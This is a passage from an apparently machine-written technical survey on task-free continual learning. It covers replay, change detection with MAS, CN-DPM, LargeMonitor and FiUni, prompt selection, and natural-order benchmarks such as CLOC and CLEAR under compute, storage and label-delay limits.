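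| Method | Split CIFAR-100, 2,000 stored | Split TinyImageNet, 4,000 stored |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled stream, with replay | 35.3 | 26.5 |
| ER-ACE | 29.9 | 23.6 |
| MIR | 29.4 | 21.3 |
| SCR | 28.3 | 16.9 |
| Random replay | 28.2 | 21.2 |
| GDumb | 18.5 | 13.1 |

MIR beat random replay by 1.2 points on one stream and 0.1 on the other, both within the variation between runs. MIR also used more computation, because selecting samples takes extra computation that the comparison did not count. ER-ACE, which only changes the loss, did at least as well on both streams.

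Replaying more samples can matter much more than choosing them carefully. With 8,000 stored images, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues raised the number of images replayed per update from 10 to 118, and the accuracy of random replay on Split CIFAR-100 rose from 34.9% to 43.0%. This matched SCR, which already replayed 118. The improvement requires more computation, because each update processes 128 images instead of 20.

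Adjusting the balance between new and stored samples also takes little compute. In one test with limited computation, *Continual Learning on a Diet* (2024) reported a score of 14.97% when half of every batch came from the buffer and 12.73% when samples were drawn uniformly.

More recent results give little reason to prefer elaborate selection. *Parabolic Continual Learning* (2025) filtered a reservoir to admit samples with high, low or middling loss, and found no significant difference in accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' 2026 graph experiments, with 100 stored items, ordinary replay beat the more elaborate DMSG on two of the three mixed Arxiv-CL streams. On Split MNIST, CoPE reached 93.9% in 2020, while the best method in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) reached 91.8% with a buffer size of 1,000, although the two experiments did not use matched conditions.

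## Inferring when the data have changed and which task is present

Without task labels, a learner that relies on a weight penalty has to infer from the stream when to record the important weights. A learner that relies on separate networks has to infer when to add another network and which one to use for a test image.

### When to record the important weights

Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, adapted Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) to streams without task boundaries. MAS measures how strongly the network's output responds to each weight:

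Ωᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ ‖gᵢ(xₖ)‖

Here gᵢ(xₖ) is the derivative of the output with respect to weight i for sample k, and N is the number of samples. The penalty has the same form as in elastic weight consolidation, with Ωᵢ as the importance of weight i. Because MAS computes importance from the output instead of the loss, a weight doesn't lose its importance just because the network has become confident and correct.

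Standard MAS computes Ωᵢ at the end of each task. The task-free version uses the loss to find a suitable moment. A low, steady loss suggests that the network has learned the current data, and a sudden rise suggests that the data have changed. The method works as follows:

1. Keep the most recent losses in a window (five of them in the face experiments below).
2. When their mean and variance both fall below set thresholds, treat this as a plateau. Update the importance weights and record the window's mean μ and standard deviation σ.
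3. Make no further updates until the mean of the window rises above μ + σ, which counts as a peak. Then wait for the next plateau.

If the losses on a plateau average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the next peak begins when the window's mean passes 0.25. If losses are independent and normally distributed, the mean of a five-loss window would exceed 0.25 by chance about 1.3% of the time. A false peak does little harm, since it only permits another update at the next plateau. The plateau thresholds matter more, because on difficult data the loss may never fall below them, and then the penalty never starts.

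The importance weights should reflect everything the network has learned, but the latest few samples are usually too similar to show this. Aljundi and colleagues therefore keep a buffer of up to 100 hard samples. After each step, it retains the samples with the highest loss among the stored and new ones. The network trains on these samples as well as using them to compute Ωᵢ. (Mislabelled samples also have high losses, so the rule is best suited to clean data.)

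Standard MAS adds each new importance estimate to the old ones. With frequent updates this would make the penalty grow until training became unstable, so the task-free version averages all the estimates. An average that favoured recent estimates made accuracy fluctuate more.

### Learning faces and avoiding walls

In the main experiment, a network learned to recognise actors from six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* or four of *Breaking Bad*, shown in order. An annotator indicated whether two sequences of face images showed the same person. The network represented each face as 100 numbers, trained to be similar for images of the same person, so new actors required no new outputs.

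On *The Big Bang Theory*, training without the penalty improved accuracy by 20% at first, but accuracy declined after the third episode. With the penalty, accuracy kept rising and ended equal to that of a single pass over shuffled data, 8% below that of several shuffled passes. On *Breaking Bad*, where lighting and scenery vary more, the penalty as much as doubled accuracy, and the method outperformed the single shuffled pass.

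Another version replaced the annotator with the rule that two faces in the same image must belong to different people. With this rule, the penalty helped only in the last episode of *The Big Bang Theory*. Only the first and last episodes had many usable images with two people.

In a navigation experiment, a simulated drone flew through four corridors with different textures, obstacles and turns. A laser sensor found the direction with the most free space, and the network learned to choose that direction from camera images alone. Without the penalty, the network tended to forget earlier corridors while training in later ones. In a small physical arena, a wheeled robot's collisions also decreased faster with the method than without it.

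These experiments show that a weight penalty can help on a stream with no marked boundaries. They provide less evidence about plateau detection, because the main comparisons turn the penalty on and off but don't test updates at fixed intervals. Aljundi and colleagues also found that the benefit shrinks as the stream becomes more like shuffled data, and that the penalty can slow adaptation when new data are more informative than old.

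### When to add another network

Continual Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture (CN-DPM) adds new networks, called experts, instead of protecting old weights (Lee, Ha et al., 2020, *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*). Each expert has a classifier, which predicts the label y of a picture x, and a generative model, which estimates how likely x is. If an expert has trained only on 0s and 1s, its generative model should give a picture of a 4 a low likelihood.

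The decision to add an expert uses a Dirichlet process, a prior for grouping data when the number of groups is unknown. Under this prior, a sample is more likely to join a large group than a small one, but it always has some chance of starting a new group. CN-DPM multiplies the prior by the two likelihoods:

score of expert k = Nₖ × p(y | x, k) × p(x | k)

score of a new expert = α × p₀(y | x) × p₀(x)

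Nₖ is the number of samples that expert k has received, p₀ comes from an untrained expert, and α controls how readily the method adds experts. Dividing an expert's score by the total gives the probability that the sample belongs to that expert.

Suppose expert 1 has learned 0s and 1s from 600 samples, expert 2 has learned 2s and 3s from 400, and α is 10. The table gives invented likelihoods for another sample of a 3 and for the first sample of a 4.

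| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | New expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 600 | 400 | 10 |
| Another 3: label likelihood | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Another 3: picture likelihood | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Another 3: probability | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.003% |
| First 4: label likelihood | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| First 4: picture likelihood | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| First 4: probability | 5% | 7% | 88% |

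The 3 goes almost entirely to expert 2. For the 4, a new expert has the highest score despite its small prior weight. If α were below 0.8, the 4 would go to expert 2 instead and start to interfere with what that expert had learned.

For real images, the image likelihoods vary over a far wider range than the label likelihoods, so the labels would have almost no effect. Lee and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the classifier's term.

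A network trained on a single sample would overfit badly, so CN-DPM first collects samples for a new expert in a short-term memory that holds 500 or 1,000. When the memory is full, the learner pauses the stream, trains the new expert on these samples until it converges, and empties the memory. This assumes that all the samples in the memory belong to the same expert.

### The difficulty of choosing an expert

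CN-DPM has no label at test time, so it weights each expert's prediction by Nₖ × p(x | k) alone. The next table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shuffled pass | 96.18 | 62.79 | 20.46 |
| CN-DPM | 93.23 | 45.21 | 20.10 |
| Reservoir replay | 85.69 | 44.00 | 10.01 |

CN-DPM almost eliminates forgetting within the experts, but it is much worse at choosing between them. On Split CIFAR-100, the experts' average accuracy on their own tasks was 55.42% just after training and 55.24% at the end of the stream. On Split CIFAR-10, the experts were 88.20% accurate on their own tasks, but the generative models identified the right task for only 48.18% of the pictures. Multiplying these two figures gives 42.5%, close to CN-DPM's overall accuracy, so most of the lost accuracy comes from errors in inferring the task.

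The number of experts also depended partly on tuning. For the classification experiments, Lee and colleagues adjusted α until CN-DPM created five experts for each five-task stream and 20 for the 20-task stream. Such a target would not be available for an unknown stream. When the goal was to generate digits, 12 experts worked better than five, so the experimenter's division into tasks isn't necessarily the best one.

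### Monitoring the stream with a separate model

A detector based on the learner's own loss has to distinguish changes in the data from changes in the learner. *LargeMonitor* (June 2026) avoids this problem by taking features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model with frozen weights. It compares the features of each incoming batch with those of recent images, typically the last 512. The comparison uses centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that is highest when the features in both sets vary together in the same way.

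A single unusual batch shouldn't trigger an alarm. LargeMonitor therefore accumulates evidence with a procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

S ← max(0, S + (m − C) − κ₁s), with an alarm when S > κ₂s

C is the current similarity, m is the median of recent similarities, and s is a measure of their spread. Suppose m is 0.80, s is 0.02, κ₁ is 0.5 and κ₂ is 6, so the alarm threshold is 0.12. One batch with a similarity of 0.75 adds 0.04 to S, and four normal batches bring S back to zero. If the similarity falls to 0.70 and stays there, each batch adds 0.09 and the alarm goes off at the second batch. A fall to 0.79 adds nothing, however long it lasts.

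After an alarm, a multimodal language model from the Qwen family examines some of the images and labels the change as new classes, a change in appearance, corrupted images or a false alarm. The learner can then, for instance, add capacity for new classes or keep corrupted images out of its memory.

LargeMonitor easily detected switches between disjoint tasks. It also detected the smaller drops in similarity on Si-Blurry streams, which fits the earlier observation that these streams keep abrupt boundaries. Changes of setting in CORe50 were harder to detect. Only the largest vision model, with 6.7 billion weights, found them all without delay, while smaller models detected changes late or missed some. The paper illustrates the detections but gives no overall false-alarm rate.

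Better detection brought modest gains in accuracy. *LargeMonitor* added the detector to the prompt method MVP and temporarily changed the number of updates per batch after each alarm. On Si-Blurry versions of CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-R (a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions), with three buffer sizes, 15 of the 18 scores rose. On average, accuracy over the stream rose by 1.7 points and final accuracy by 0.5. Many differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the change in the amount of training could have contributed to the gains.

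Even less evidence supports the diagnosis step. On a ten-task stream that mixed new classes, new visual styles and corrupted pictures, adjusting MVP to the type of change raised average accuracy from 80.51% to 82.14%, but final accuracy only from 82.06% to 82.24%. The paper calls this version an "oracle" at one point, which would normally mean the learner received the true type of each change.

### Reusing, expanding or adding an adapter

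FiUni, the method in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (August 2026), uses the same signal to detect a change and to decide which part of a language model to train. It builds on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 768 × 768 matrix, it contains 589,824 weights. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so the adapter has only 6,144 trainable weights. A continual learner can use a different adapter for each task, provided it can identify the task it is training on.

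For each group of incoming samples, FiUni finds the main directions in which a layer's inputs vary (V) and the main directions of the gradients at its output (U). It compares these with the directions it has stored for earlier data:

s = ½ × [‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖²/r + ‖VᵢᵀVⱼ‖²/r]

Here r is the number of directions. The similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for perpendicular ones. If two groups share three of four gradient directions and two of four input directions, and the rest are perpendicular, their similarity is (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625.

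In the experiments with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, FiUni reused an existing adapter when the similarity was at least 0.7, expanded the closest adapter when it was between 0.6 and 0.7, and created a new one when it was below 0.6. The similarity of 0.625 above would lead to an expansion. At test time, FiUni adds all its adapters to the original weights, so unlike CN-DPM, it doesn't have to guess which task a test sample belongs to.

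FiUni sometimes detects a change that barely affects the loss. It created a new adapter when the stream moved from Amazon reviews to questions from Yahoo Answers, although the loss had no marked peak. Its decisions do not always match the boundaries between datasets. It reused the adapter for Yelp reviews when Amazon reviews arrived, and expanded an adapter several times within DBpedia, a varied set of encyclopedia entries. Such decisions can make sense, but they depend on the chosen thresholds, a problem Korte and colleagues warn about for boundary detectors in general.

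The table gives average final scores (%) on a short stream of four text datasets, a long stream of 15, and TRACE, which has eight tasks including translation-like summaries, code and mathematics. O-LoRA keeps the adapters of different tasks orthogonal and needs task boundaries.

| Method | T5-large, short | T5-large, long | T5-large, TRACE | Llama, short | Llama, long | Llama, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
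| Plain sequential LoRA | 39.3 | 4.2 | 12.1 | 74.9 | 65.9 | 28.2 |
| O-LoRA | 72.0 | 67.9 | 23.1 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 28.5 |
| LoRA with replay | 73.3 | 73.6 | 34.0 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 33.0 |
| FiUni | 75.0 | 68.3 | 32.9 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 55.2 |

FiUni beats O-LoRA in every comparison without using task boundaries, and it trains about a tenth as many weights on the long T5 stream. But with the smaller T5 model, replay does better than FiUni on the long stream and on TRACE. With Llama, FiUni leads replay by 1 to 3 points on the text streams and by 22 points on TRACE. Task detection alone seems unlikely to explain so much larger a lead on TRACE.

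### Choosing a prompt as guessing a hidden task

The prompts in methods such as DualPrompt and MVP are short lists of trained vectors, not written instructions. The frozen model processes them together with the vectors that represent the image. In a common version called prefix tuning, the prompts are added only in the attention layers, where the model combines information from different parts of the image.

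Many continual learning methods keep a pool of prompts, each with a key. A frozen model turns each image into a query, and the method selects the prompt whose key is most similar to the query. If different prompts specialise in different tasks, selecting a prompt amounts to guessing which task the image belongs to.

*Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (April 2026) found that these guesses are often poor. On CIFAR-100, DualPrompt chose the prompt for the right task less than half the time, even though it had task identifiers during training. L2P, which works without identifiers, chose prompts that had no clear relation to the image's class.

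The paper then tested whether the choice mattered, using a Si-Blurry version of CIFAR-100 with no replay. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Prompts in each pool | Selection | Final accuracy (%) | Average over stream (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most similar key | 82.12 | 79.89 |
| 10 | Random | 81.85 | 79.78 |
| 1 | None | 82.38 | 81.05 |

The standard deviations are around 2 points, so the three versions perform about equally well. Removing selection also cut the number of trainable weights by about three quarters. The tested form of selection therefore added nothing, but a correct guess could still be useful, since the similarity-based selector seldom guessed correctly.

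The output layer mattered much more. The paper's own method, SinglePrompt, uses one prompt per layer and compares only the directions of a picture's features and each class's weights. During training it also leaves out classes missing from the current batch, much as ER-ACE does for incoming samples. SinglePrompt's final accuracy was 87.53%, compared with 82.37% with an ordinary linear output layer and 51.81% without leaving out the missing classes.

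### Tasks with a single class

Prompt methods can fail when each task contains very few classes. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) started with two classes and then added one at a time. Most of the prompt methods they tested collapsed, even though these methods could train repeatedly on each class. A simple classifier on the same frozen features reached 86.8% on CIFAR images after only one pass, compared with 93.8% for joint training.

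Prabhu and colleagues suggest that a prompt trained to separate 20 or 50 classes learns distinctions that also help with later classes, whereas a prompt trained on two classes learns very little that is generally useful. They did not test this explanation directly, but the earlier comparison of one-class and five-class sessions is consistent with it.

SinglePrompt would probably not solve this problem because, like ER-ACE, it learns nothing from a one-class batch without replay. Its good results come from Si-Blurry streams, where a batch of 32 images usually contains many classes.

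### Gradual changes, false alarms and returning data

Gradual change is difficult for most detectors. In the earlier graph experiments, task-free MAS lost its advantage over plain training when 30% of each task was spread over the stream. If CN-DPM's short-term memory fills up halfway through a slow transition from cats to dogs, the new expert trains on both. LargeMonitor's store of recent pictures changes along with the stream, so a slow enough change may never produce a large difference.

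Requiring repeated evidence reduces false alarms but delays the response. FiUni normally needs two consecutive groups of samples to agree before it reuses or creates an adapter. If noise alone suggested a new task in one group out of 20, and errors were independent, two groups in a row would do so once in 400. Neighbouring samples tend to be similar, so the real improvement is probably smaller. FiUni also waits 10 to 200 steps between changes, depending on the benchmark, and could miss a short task during that time.

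The harm from a false alarm depends on how the method responds. In CN-DPM, an unnecessary expert takes up memory and divides the training data, though Lee and colleagues also describe a way to remove redundant experts. A missed change can be worse, because new samples then train an expert or adapter that holds older knowledge.

A method needs a long-term record to recognise returning data. CN-DPM can send a returning digit to its old expert, and FiUni can reuse an old adapter. LargeMonitor compares each batch only with recent pictures, so it would register the return of an old task as another change. The loss-based version of MAS keeps a single set of importance weights and cannot identify which earlier data have returned.

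When every chunk mixes several tasks, there is no single boundary to find. StrLoRA, which Che and colleagues developed for such streams, chooses adapters for each sample using the written instruction that accompanies the picture, because a request to read a book cover and a request to name a place may be easier to tell apart than the pictures. On their randomly mixed stream, StrLoRA averaged 61.85%, compared with 59.59% for a single adapter and 51.35% for SMoLoRA, a routing method designed for one task at a time. It also reduced average forgetting from 4.77% to 1.91%. More than half of the accuracy gain came from one of the nine test datasets, which contains photographs of places.

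### Comparison with methods that do not detect changes

For image classification, there is little evidence that detecting changes works better than using a method that doesn't need to detect them. The table shows final accuracy (%) on Si-Blurry streams. The methods in the first three rows store no images, and those in the last two store 2,000.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
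| MVP | 64.70 | 59.35 | 31.71 |
| MVP with LargeMonitor | 63.06 | 61.36 | 33.99 |
| SinglePrompt | 87.53 | 82.87 | 58.88 |
| MVP with LargeMonitor and replay | 84.17 | 76.53 | 49.28 |
| SinglePrompt with replay | 88.34 | 81.67 | 59.87 |

SinglePrompt leads by more than 20 points without replay and by 4 to 11 with it. The comparison changes the whole learner, so it doesn't rule out that detection could also help SinglePrompt. However, knowing the boundaries may help SinglePrompt little on these streams. When the share of disjoint classes in CIFAR-100 rose from 0% to 100%, its final accuracy fell only from 88.15% to 86.89%. DualPrompt lost almost 24 points over the same range.

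CN-DPM beat reservoir replay in its own paper's experiments, but CoPE later did slightly better on all three datasets without detecting tasks. RanDumb, by Prabhu and colleagues, doesn't detect tasks or learn features. It passes the pixels through a fixed random transformation and picks the class with the nearest mean, using running averages for the means and adjusting the distances for how the features vary together. RanDumb scored 55.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.6% on CIFAR-100, while CN-DPM scored 48.8% and 22.5% in the same comparison.

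RanDumb's final averages do not depend on the order of the samples, so blurred boundaries and returning classes cannot cause forgetting. But its features never improve, and a deep network scored 74.2% and 33.0% after one shuffled pass. Running averages would also keep counting old labels after their meaning had changed.

The strongest evidence for detection comes from FiUni with Llama, which outperformed replay without storing past samples. But its test streams present whole datasets in sequence, with at most one mixed batch at each switch. Streams that shift gradually between the same datasets would be a harder test of whether the detector helps.

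## Streams in their natural order and the limits that apply in practice

Generators such as Si-Blurry let an experimenter choose the order of a stream, so the resulting stream is weak evidence of the order in which data arrive in practice. Several newer datasets keep photographs in the order people uploaded them. They offer a better test of the claim that data-incremental learning is realistic, although sample order is only one part of that claim. The setting usually also limits memory, passes over the data and labels, and each limit may or may not apply to a real system.

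### Photographs in the order of their upload

CLOC, short for Continual Localization, contains 39 million photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2007 and 2014. The learner predicts which of 712 regions each photograph comes from. The labels come from the photographs' location data, so they need no manual annotation. The mix of places keeps changing as different people upload photographs. The task is hard even without this change. According to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), ordinary training on shuffled data gets only 10–20% of held-out photographs right.

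Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) introduced Continual Google Landmarks (CGLM) in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*. Its classes are 10,788 landmarks, and its labels come from an existing Google dataset. They removed landmarks with fewer than 25 pictures and sorted the remaining pictures by upload date. They give the dataset's size as both 430,000 and 580,000 pictures, apparently depending on which reserved pictures they count. The popularity of landmarks changes quickly, and some appear far more often than others.

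CLEAR covers the years 2004 to 2014, and its task is to sort pictures into ordinary object classes. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, chose ten subjects whose appearance changed over that decade, including computers, cameras, dresses and cosplay, and added a background class. Laptops changed shape, for example, and "camera" came to include smartphones. Labelling took more work than it did for CLOC. CLIP, a pretrained model that matches pictures to text, selected the best-matching 0.1% of pictures for each subject. About 20% of its choices were wrong, so at least three crowd workers checked each one. This produced 3,300 labelled pictures for each of ten consecutive periods.

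### Little forgetting on CLEAR

The table gives average percentage accuracy on CLEAR for the period the model had just learned, the next period and all earlier periods. The methods in the last two rows train only an output layer, using features that a network had learned from 700,000 older, unlabelled pictures.

| Training | Same period | Next period | Earlier periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation, from scratch | 76.6 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
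| Learning without Forgetting, from scratch | 77.8 | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Random sample of all periods, pretrained features | 89.3 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Newest period only, pretrained features | 91.6 | 90.5 | 91.7 |

On CLEAR, a classifier trained only on the newest period did just as well on the earlier ones. On Split MNIST, a classifier trained this way forgets every digit except the latest pair. CLEAR causes much less forgetting because every class is present in every period and its appearance changes gradually. Training on the newest pictures even beat training on a random sample of all periods, probably because the random sample had the same fixed size and so left out most of the new pictures.

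Classifiers lost more accuracy by going out of date than by forgetting. In one experiment, a classifier trained on the first period scored about 90% on that period and 82% on the last. Lin and colleagues recommend testing a model on the period after its training data, because a deployed model always has to handle newer pictures.

Forgetting is much worse on CLOC and CGLM, as the experiments below show, so a natural order doesn't imply any particular amount of forgetting. CLEAR, as Lin and colleagues ran it, is also not data-incremental, because the learner knew where each period ended and could go through that period's pictures repeatedly.

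### Boundaries and repeated passes

Natural streams do not come divided into tasks. Korte and colleagues point out that CLOC leaves the division undefined, while CLEAR imposes one by time period. First-person video has no obvious divisions either. *Wanderlust* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides long recordings in which the surroundings change as the camera wearer travels. In *Lifelong Wandering* (2022), an agent moves through a series of rooms, and from one room to the next some kinds of object appear, some disappear and others persist.

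Many changes outside the laboratory happen on known dates. A shop knows when it adds a new product line, and a hospital knows when it replaces a scanner. Such a date is a boundary signal, and ignoring it during training needlessly discards useful information. The signal may still be incomplete, because customers' tastes can shift between product launches and the hospital's patients can change while the scanner stays the same.

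The one-pass rule is similarly justified in only some cases. It makes sense for what Cossu and colleagues call natural streams, such as sensor readings that arrive in real time. In an artificial stream, a program reads a large dataset in chunks because it can't process it all at once. The data are still on disk after the first pass, so the learner could reread them if time allowed.

Training in one pass also doesn't guarantee fast learning. Lin and colleagues cite GEM, which uses each new sample once but solves a computationally demanding optimisation problem at every update. If the real limit is time or money, an experiment should restrict those directly.

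### Is storage or computation the limit?

Most of the methods described so far keep only a few hundred or a few thousand samples. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* argues that limiting storage is the wrong restriction for most commercial systems. At 2017 cloud prices, storing all of CLOC costs about $83, while training on it with plain replay costs more than $2,000. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* makes the same comparison for CLEAR, which costs at most 6 cents a month to store and about $100 for a single training run.

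The difference is not always so large. By the latter paper's figures, one of its runs on CGLM costs about $10 and storing the pictures costs $2 a month, so five months of storage costs about as much as the run. A company that trains every week would still spend far more on computation than on storage, but one that trains once a year might not.

Unlimited storage hardly helps if the learner has no time to use it. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues let every method keep all past pictures but allowed only one update per incoming batch, using equal numbers of new and stored pictures. At that ratio, the network can revisit each picture about once on average. On CLOC, the usual methods did about as well as they had in earlier experiments with 40,000 stored pictures, and forgot nearly everything they had learned.

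The alternative that Prabhu, Cai and colleagues propose does almost no training. It handles each picture as follows:

1. A frozen pretrained network and a small added network turn the picture into 256 numbers.
2. The method finds the most similar stored pictures and predicts their most common label.
3. It receives the correct label and stores it with the 256 numbers.

An approximate search compares each new picture with only a few hundred stored ones, so it takes less time than computing the features, even with 40 million pictures in memory. The method beat the trained networks by 35 points on CGLM and 5 on CLOC when predicting the next samples. On held-out pictures from the whole stream, its lead was about 20 points on both.

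The method can't forget a stored example, and a boundary signal wouldn't help it. But it never improves its features, so it depends on a pretrained network that suits the data. Other classifiers using the same frozen features fell to roughly chance level on CLOC, so good features alone weren't enough.

### Simple and elaborate methods on a fixed budget

In the equal-compute experiments described earlier, elaborate ways of choosing samples did worse than random selection. Prabhu and colleagues also tested distillation, giving it two thirds as many updates as plain replay because running the frozen copy takes extra computation. The next table shows accuracy averaged over 20 steps for replay and for one of the best distillation methods.

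| Stream | Plain replay | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, shuffled | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| New ImageNet classes, in order | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| CGLM, by upload date | 35.7 | 26.4 |

The two ImageNet results are close, but distillation is 9 points behind on CGLM, where the budget was only 100 updates per step. The final gap was 11.4 points when Prabhu and colleagues cut the budget to 40 updates, and 3.9 points when they raised it to 400, so limited training explains much of the difference. Several corrections to the output layer required almost no extra computation, but none consistently beat plain replay.

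Prabhu and colleagues compared simple and elaborate methods that can all run without knowing a sample's task at test time. They excluded methods that need this information because their streams don't provide it, so their results don't show that knowing the tasks is useless. They also use "data incremental" in an unusual sense, for a stream that presents the new classes in random order.

### Privacy and devices

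The usual objection to storing everything is privacy. The law or a company's own rules may require the company to delete personal data after a few months, however cheap storage is. Prabhu and colleagues answer that a small replay buffer doesn't satisfy such rules either, because the learning algorithm chooses which samples to keep and may keep some of them indefinitely. Deleting the data also doesn't necessarily delete the information, because a network can memorise what it was trained on. Researchers have reconstructed training pictures from a network's weights.

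This is a good argument against treating a small buffer as a privacy measure, but it doesn't make unlimited storage acceptable. Deletion rules still limit what a learner can store, by age rather than by number of samples. If a company has to delete pictures after 90 days, its learner can keep everything from the last 90 days and nothing older. Reservoir sampling would break this rule because it keeps old and new samples with equal probability. A benchmark could impose such a time limit, which would test something that a fixed buffer size does not.

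If the obligation extends to what the model has learned, forgetting may even be desirable. The nearest-neighbour method has an advantage because deleting a person's stored entries also removes their influence on later votes. A network trained on the same pictures would need a further procedure to remove that influence.

The case for small memories is stronger on devices that work offline, as Prabhu, Cai and colleagues concede. At the price they use, about 4 terabytes of storage costs $83. That is cheap for a data centre, but a phone normally holds less than 4 terabytes. They also describe training on CLOC with replay as "not currently feasible" on mobile devices. On a phone or small robot, storage and computation can both be limited, and sending the data elsewhere may be slow or prohibited.

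### A stream that does not wait

In most experiments, the next batch arrives only after the learner has finished with the last one, however long that takes. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) instead tests learners on data that keeps arriving while they train. Its example is a system that checks 350,000 tweets a minute for misinformation. If the system needs ten minutes to train on one minute's tweets, over three million more will arrive in the meantime, and an outdated model will have to check them.

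In their protocol, a method that needs k times as much computation as plain replay updates the model only once every k batches. It skips the training data in between, while the old model keeps making predictions. They tested this on CLOC with 128 new pictures per batch, a pretrained network and 40,000 stored pictures, and measured accuracy on each incoming batch before training on it.

| Method | Relative cost | Share of batches used | Accuracy (%) |
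|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 100% | 20.3 |
| ER-ACE | 1 | 100% | 19.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 1.33 | 75% | 18.7 |
| RWalk | 2 | 50% | 16.1 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 40% | 11.9 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 33% | 13.6 |
| GSS | 6 | 17% | 9.1 |

(RWalk penalises changes to important weights. PoLRS trains three copies of the network to adjust the learning rate.)

Methods that need more computation almost always rank lower. To find out how much of this was due to missed data, Ghunaim and colleagues slowed plain replay to match each competitor, so that it skipped the same batches and used the extra time for more updates. It still won, but by at most 3.5 points. GSS trails full-speed replay by 11 points, so at least two thirds of that difference comes from falling behind the stream.

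The methods that need more computation have other weaknesses besides speed. In a second test, the stream was slow enough for every method to use every batch, and plain replay could use the spare time for additional updates. Replay then beat GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5. RWalk beat replay only when replay had to leave the spare time unused.

These results are strong evidence that comparisons should count computation, but weaker evidence of how well any of the methods interprets the pictures. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) got 17% on CLOC by guessing from the latest labels without using the pictures. Plain replay's 20.3% is not much higher, although it had to predict 128 pictures at a time and so couldn't use each label immediately.

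How realistic the protocol is depends on the application. New data keeps arriving while a moderation system or a moving robot trains, whereas a company sorting an archive can let training take as long as necessary.

### Late and missing labels

The experiments above also assume that the correct label arrives right after each prediction. Cossu and colleagues describe this as standard in streaming research, where each sample's label arrives before the next sample. The assumption suits short-term forecasting, such as predicting the next hour's electricity demand, because the correct answer becomes available an hour later without anyone having to provide it.

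Testing a learner on each example before revealing its label suits photographs less well. CLOC presents pictures in their natural order, but its supply of labels is rather artificial. Each picture already comes with its location, which the experimenter hides until the learner has guessed it. A system that received such a picture would not need to guess the location. It would need to guess for pictures without location data, but those provide no label to learn from.

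CLEAR better reflects the cost of labelling. Its ten labelled periods contain about seven million pictures, of which 33,000, or about 0.5%, have checked labels. Someone running such a system would probably receive labels for only a small sample of the pictures, some time after the pictures arrive. The agent in *Lifelong Wandering* also gets labels for only some of what it sees.

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) studies labels that arrive late on four datasets in time order: CLOC, CGLM, satellite images from 2002 to 2017, and American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013. How much the data changes during a delay of the same number of batches can vary greatly between such streams. Land use may look much the same a month later, whereas the places that people photograph can change within hours.

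Late labels and slow training both leave the model out of date, but they need different remedies. If training is slow, a method that needs less computation or more hardware can help. If labels are late, more computing power cannot supply them, but the learner already has the new pictures and may have time to spare. It could use the unlabelled pictures to improve its features until the labels arrive.

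Delayed labels also cause problems for methods that detect changes. Task-free Memory Aware Synapses detects a change from a rise in the loss, which it can't compute without labels. If the labels arrive 50 batches late, it detects the change 50 batches late. LargeMonitor compares the images themselves, so it could react immediately, but it would miss a change that affected only the correct labels.

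### Starting from scratch

Experiments on Split MNIST usually start with random weights, which helps isolate the effect of the stream. Image classifiers today normally start from a pretrained network. On CLEAR, pretraining made a much bigger difference than the choice of continual learning method. The best result from scratch was 77.8% on the current period, while an output layer on pretrained features reached 91.9%.

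Pretraining can also save computation. On CGLM, Prabhu and colleagues compared training the whole network with training only its output layer, which needs less computation per update and so allows three times as many updates. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, training only the output layer scored 23.7 points lower than training the whole network. With a stronger network also trained on a billion Instagram pictures, the gap was 9.5 points. Training only the output layer of the stronger network beat training the whole of the weaker one by an average of 8 points.

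Starting from scratch still makes sense when no suitable pretrained network exists, for instance for an unusual sensor. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* tested both cases on CLOC and reports almost double the previous best average accuracy in each, so learning features from the stream itself is possible if the stream is long enough. (The test counted the very next picture, so part of the gain may come from runs of similar pictures.)

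### How companies update their models

Periodic retraining from scratch seems to be the most common practice. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues cites a 2022 book by Chip Huyen for this, and adds that even continuing to train an existing network on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results. These sources are a few years old and don't establish how often companies retrain in 2026.

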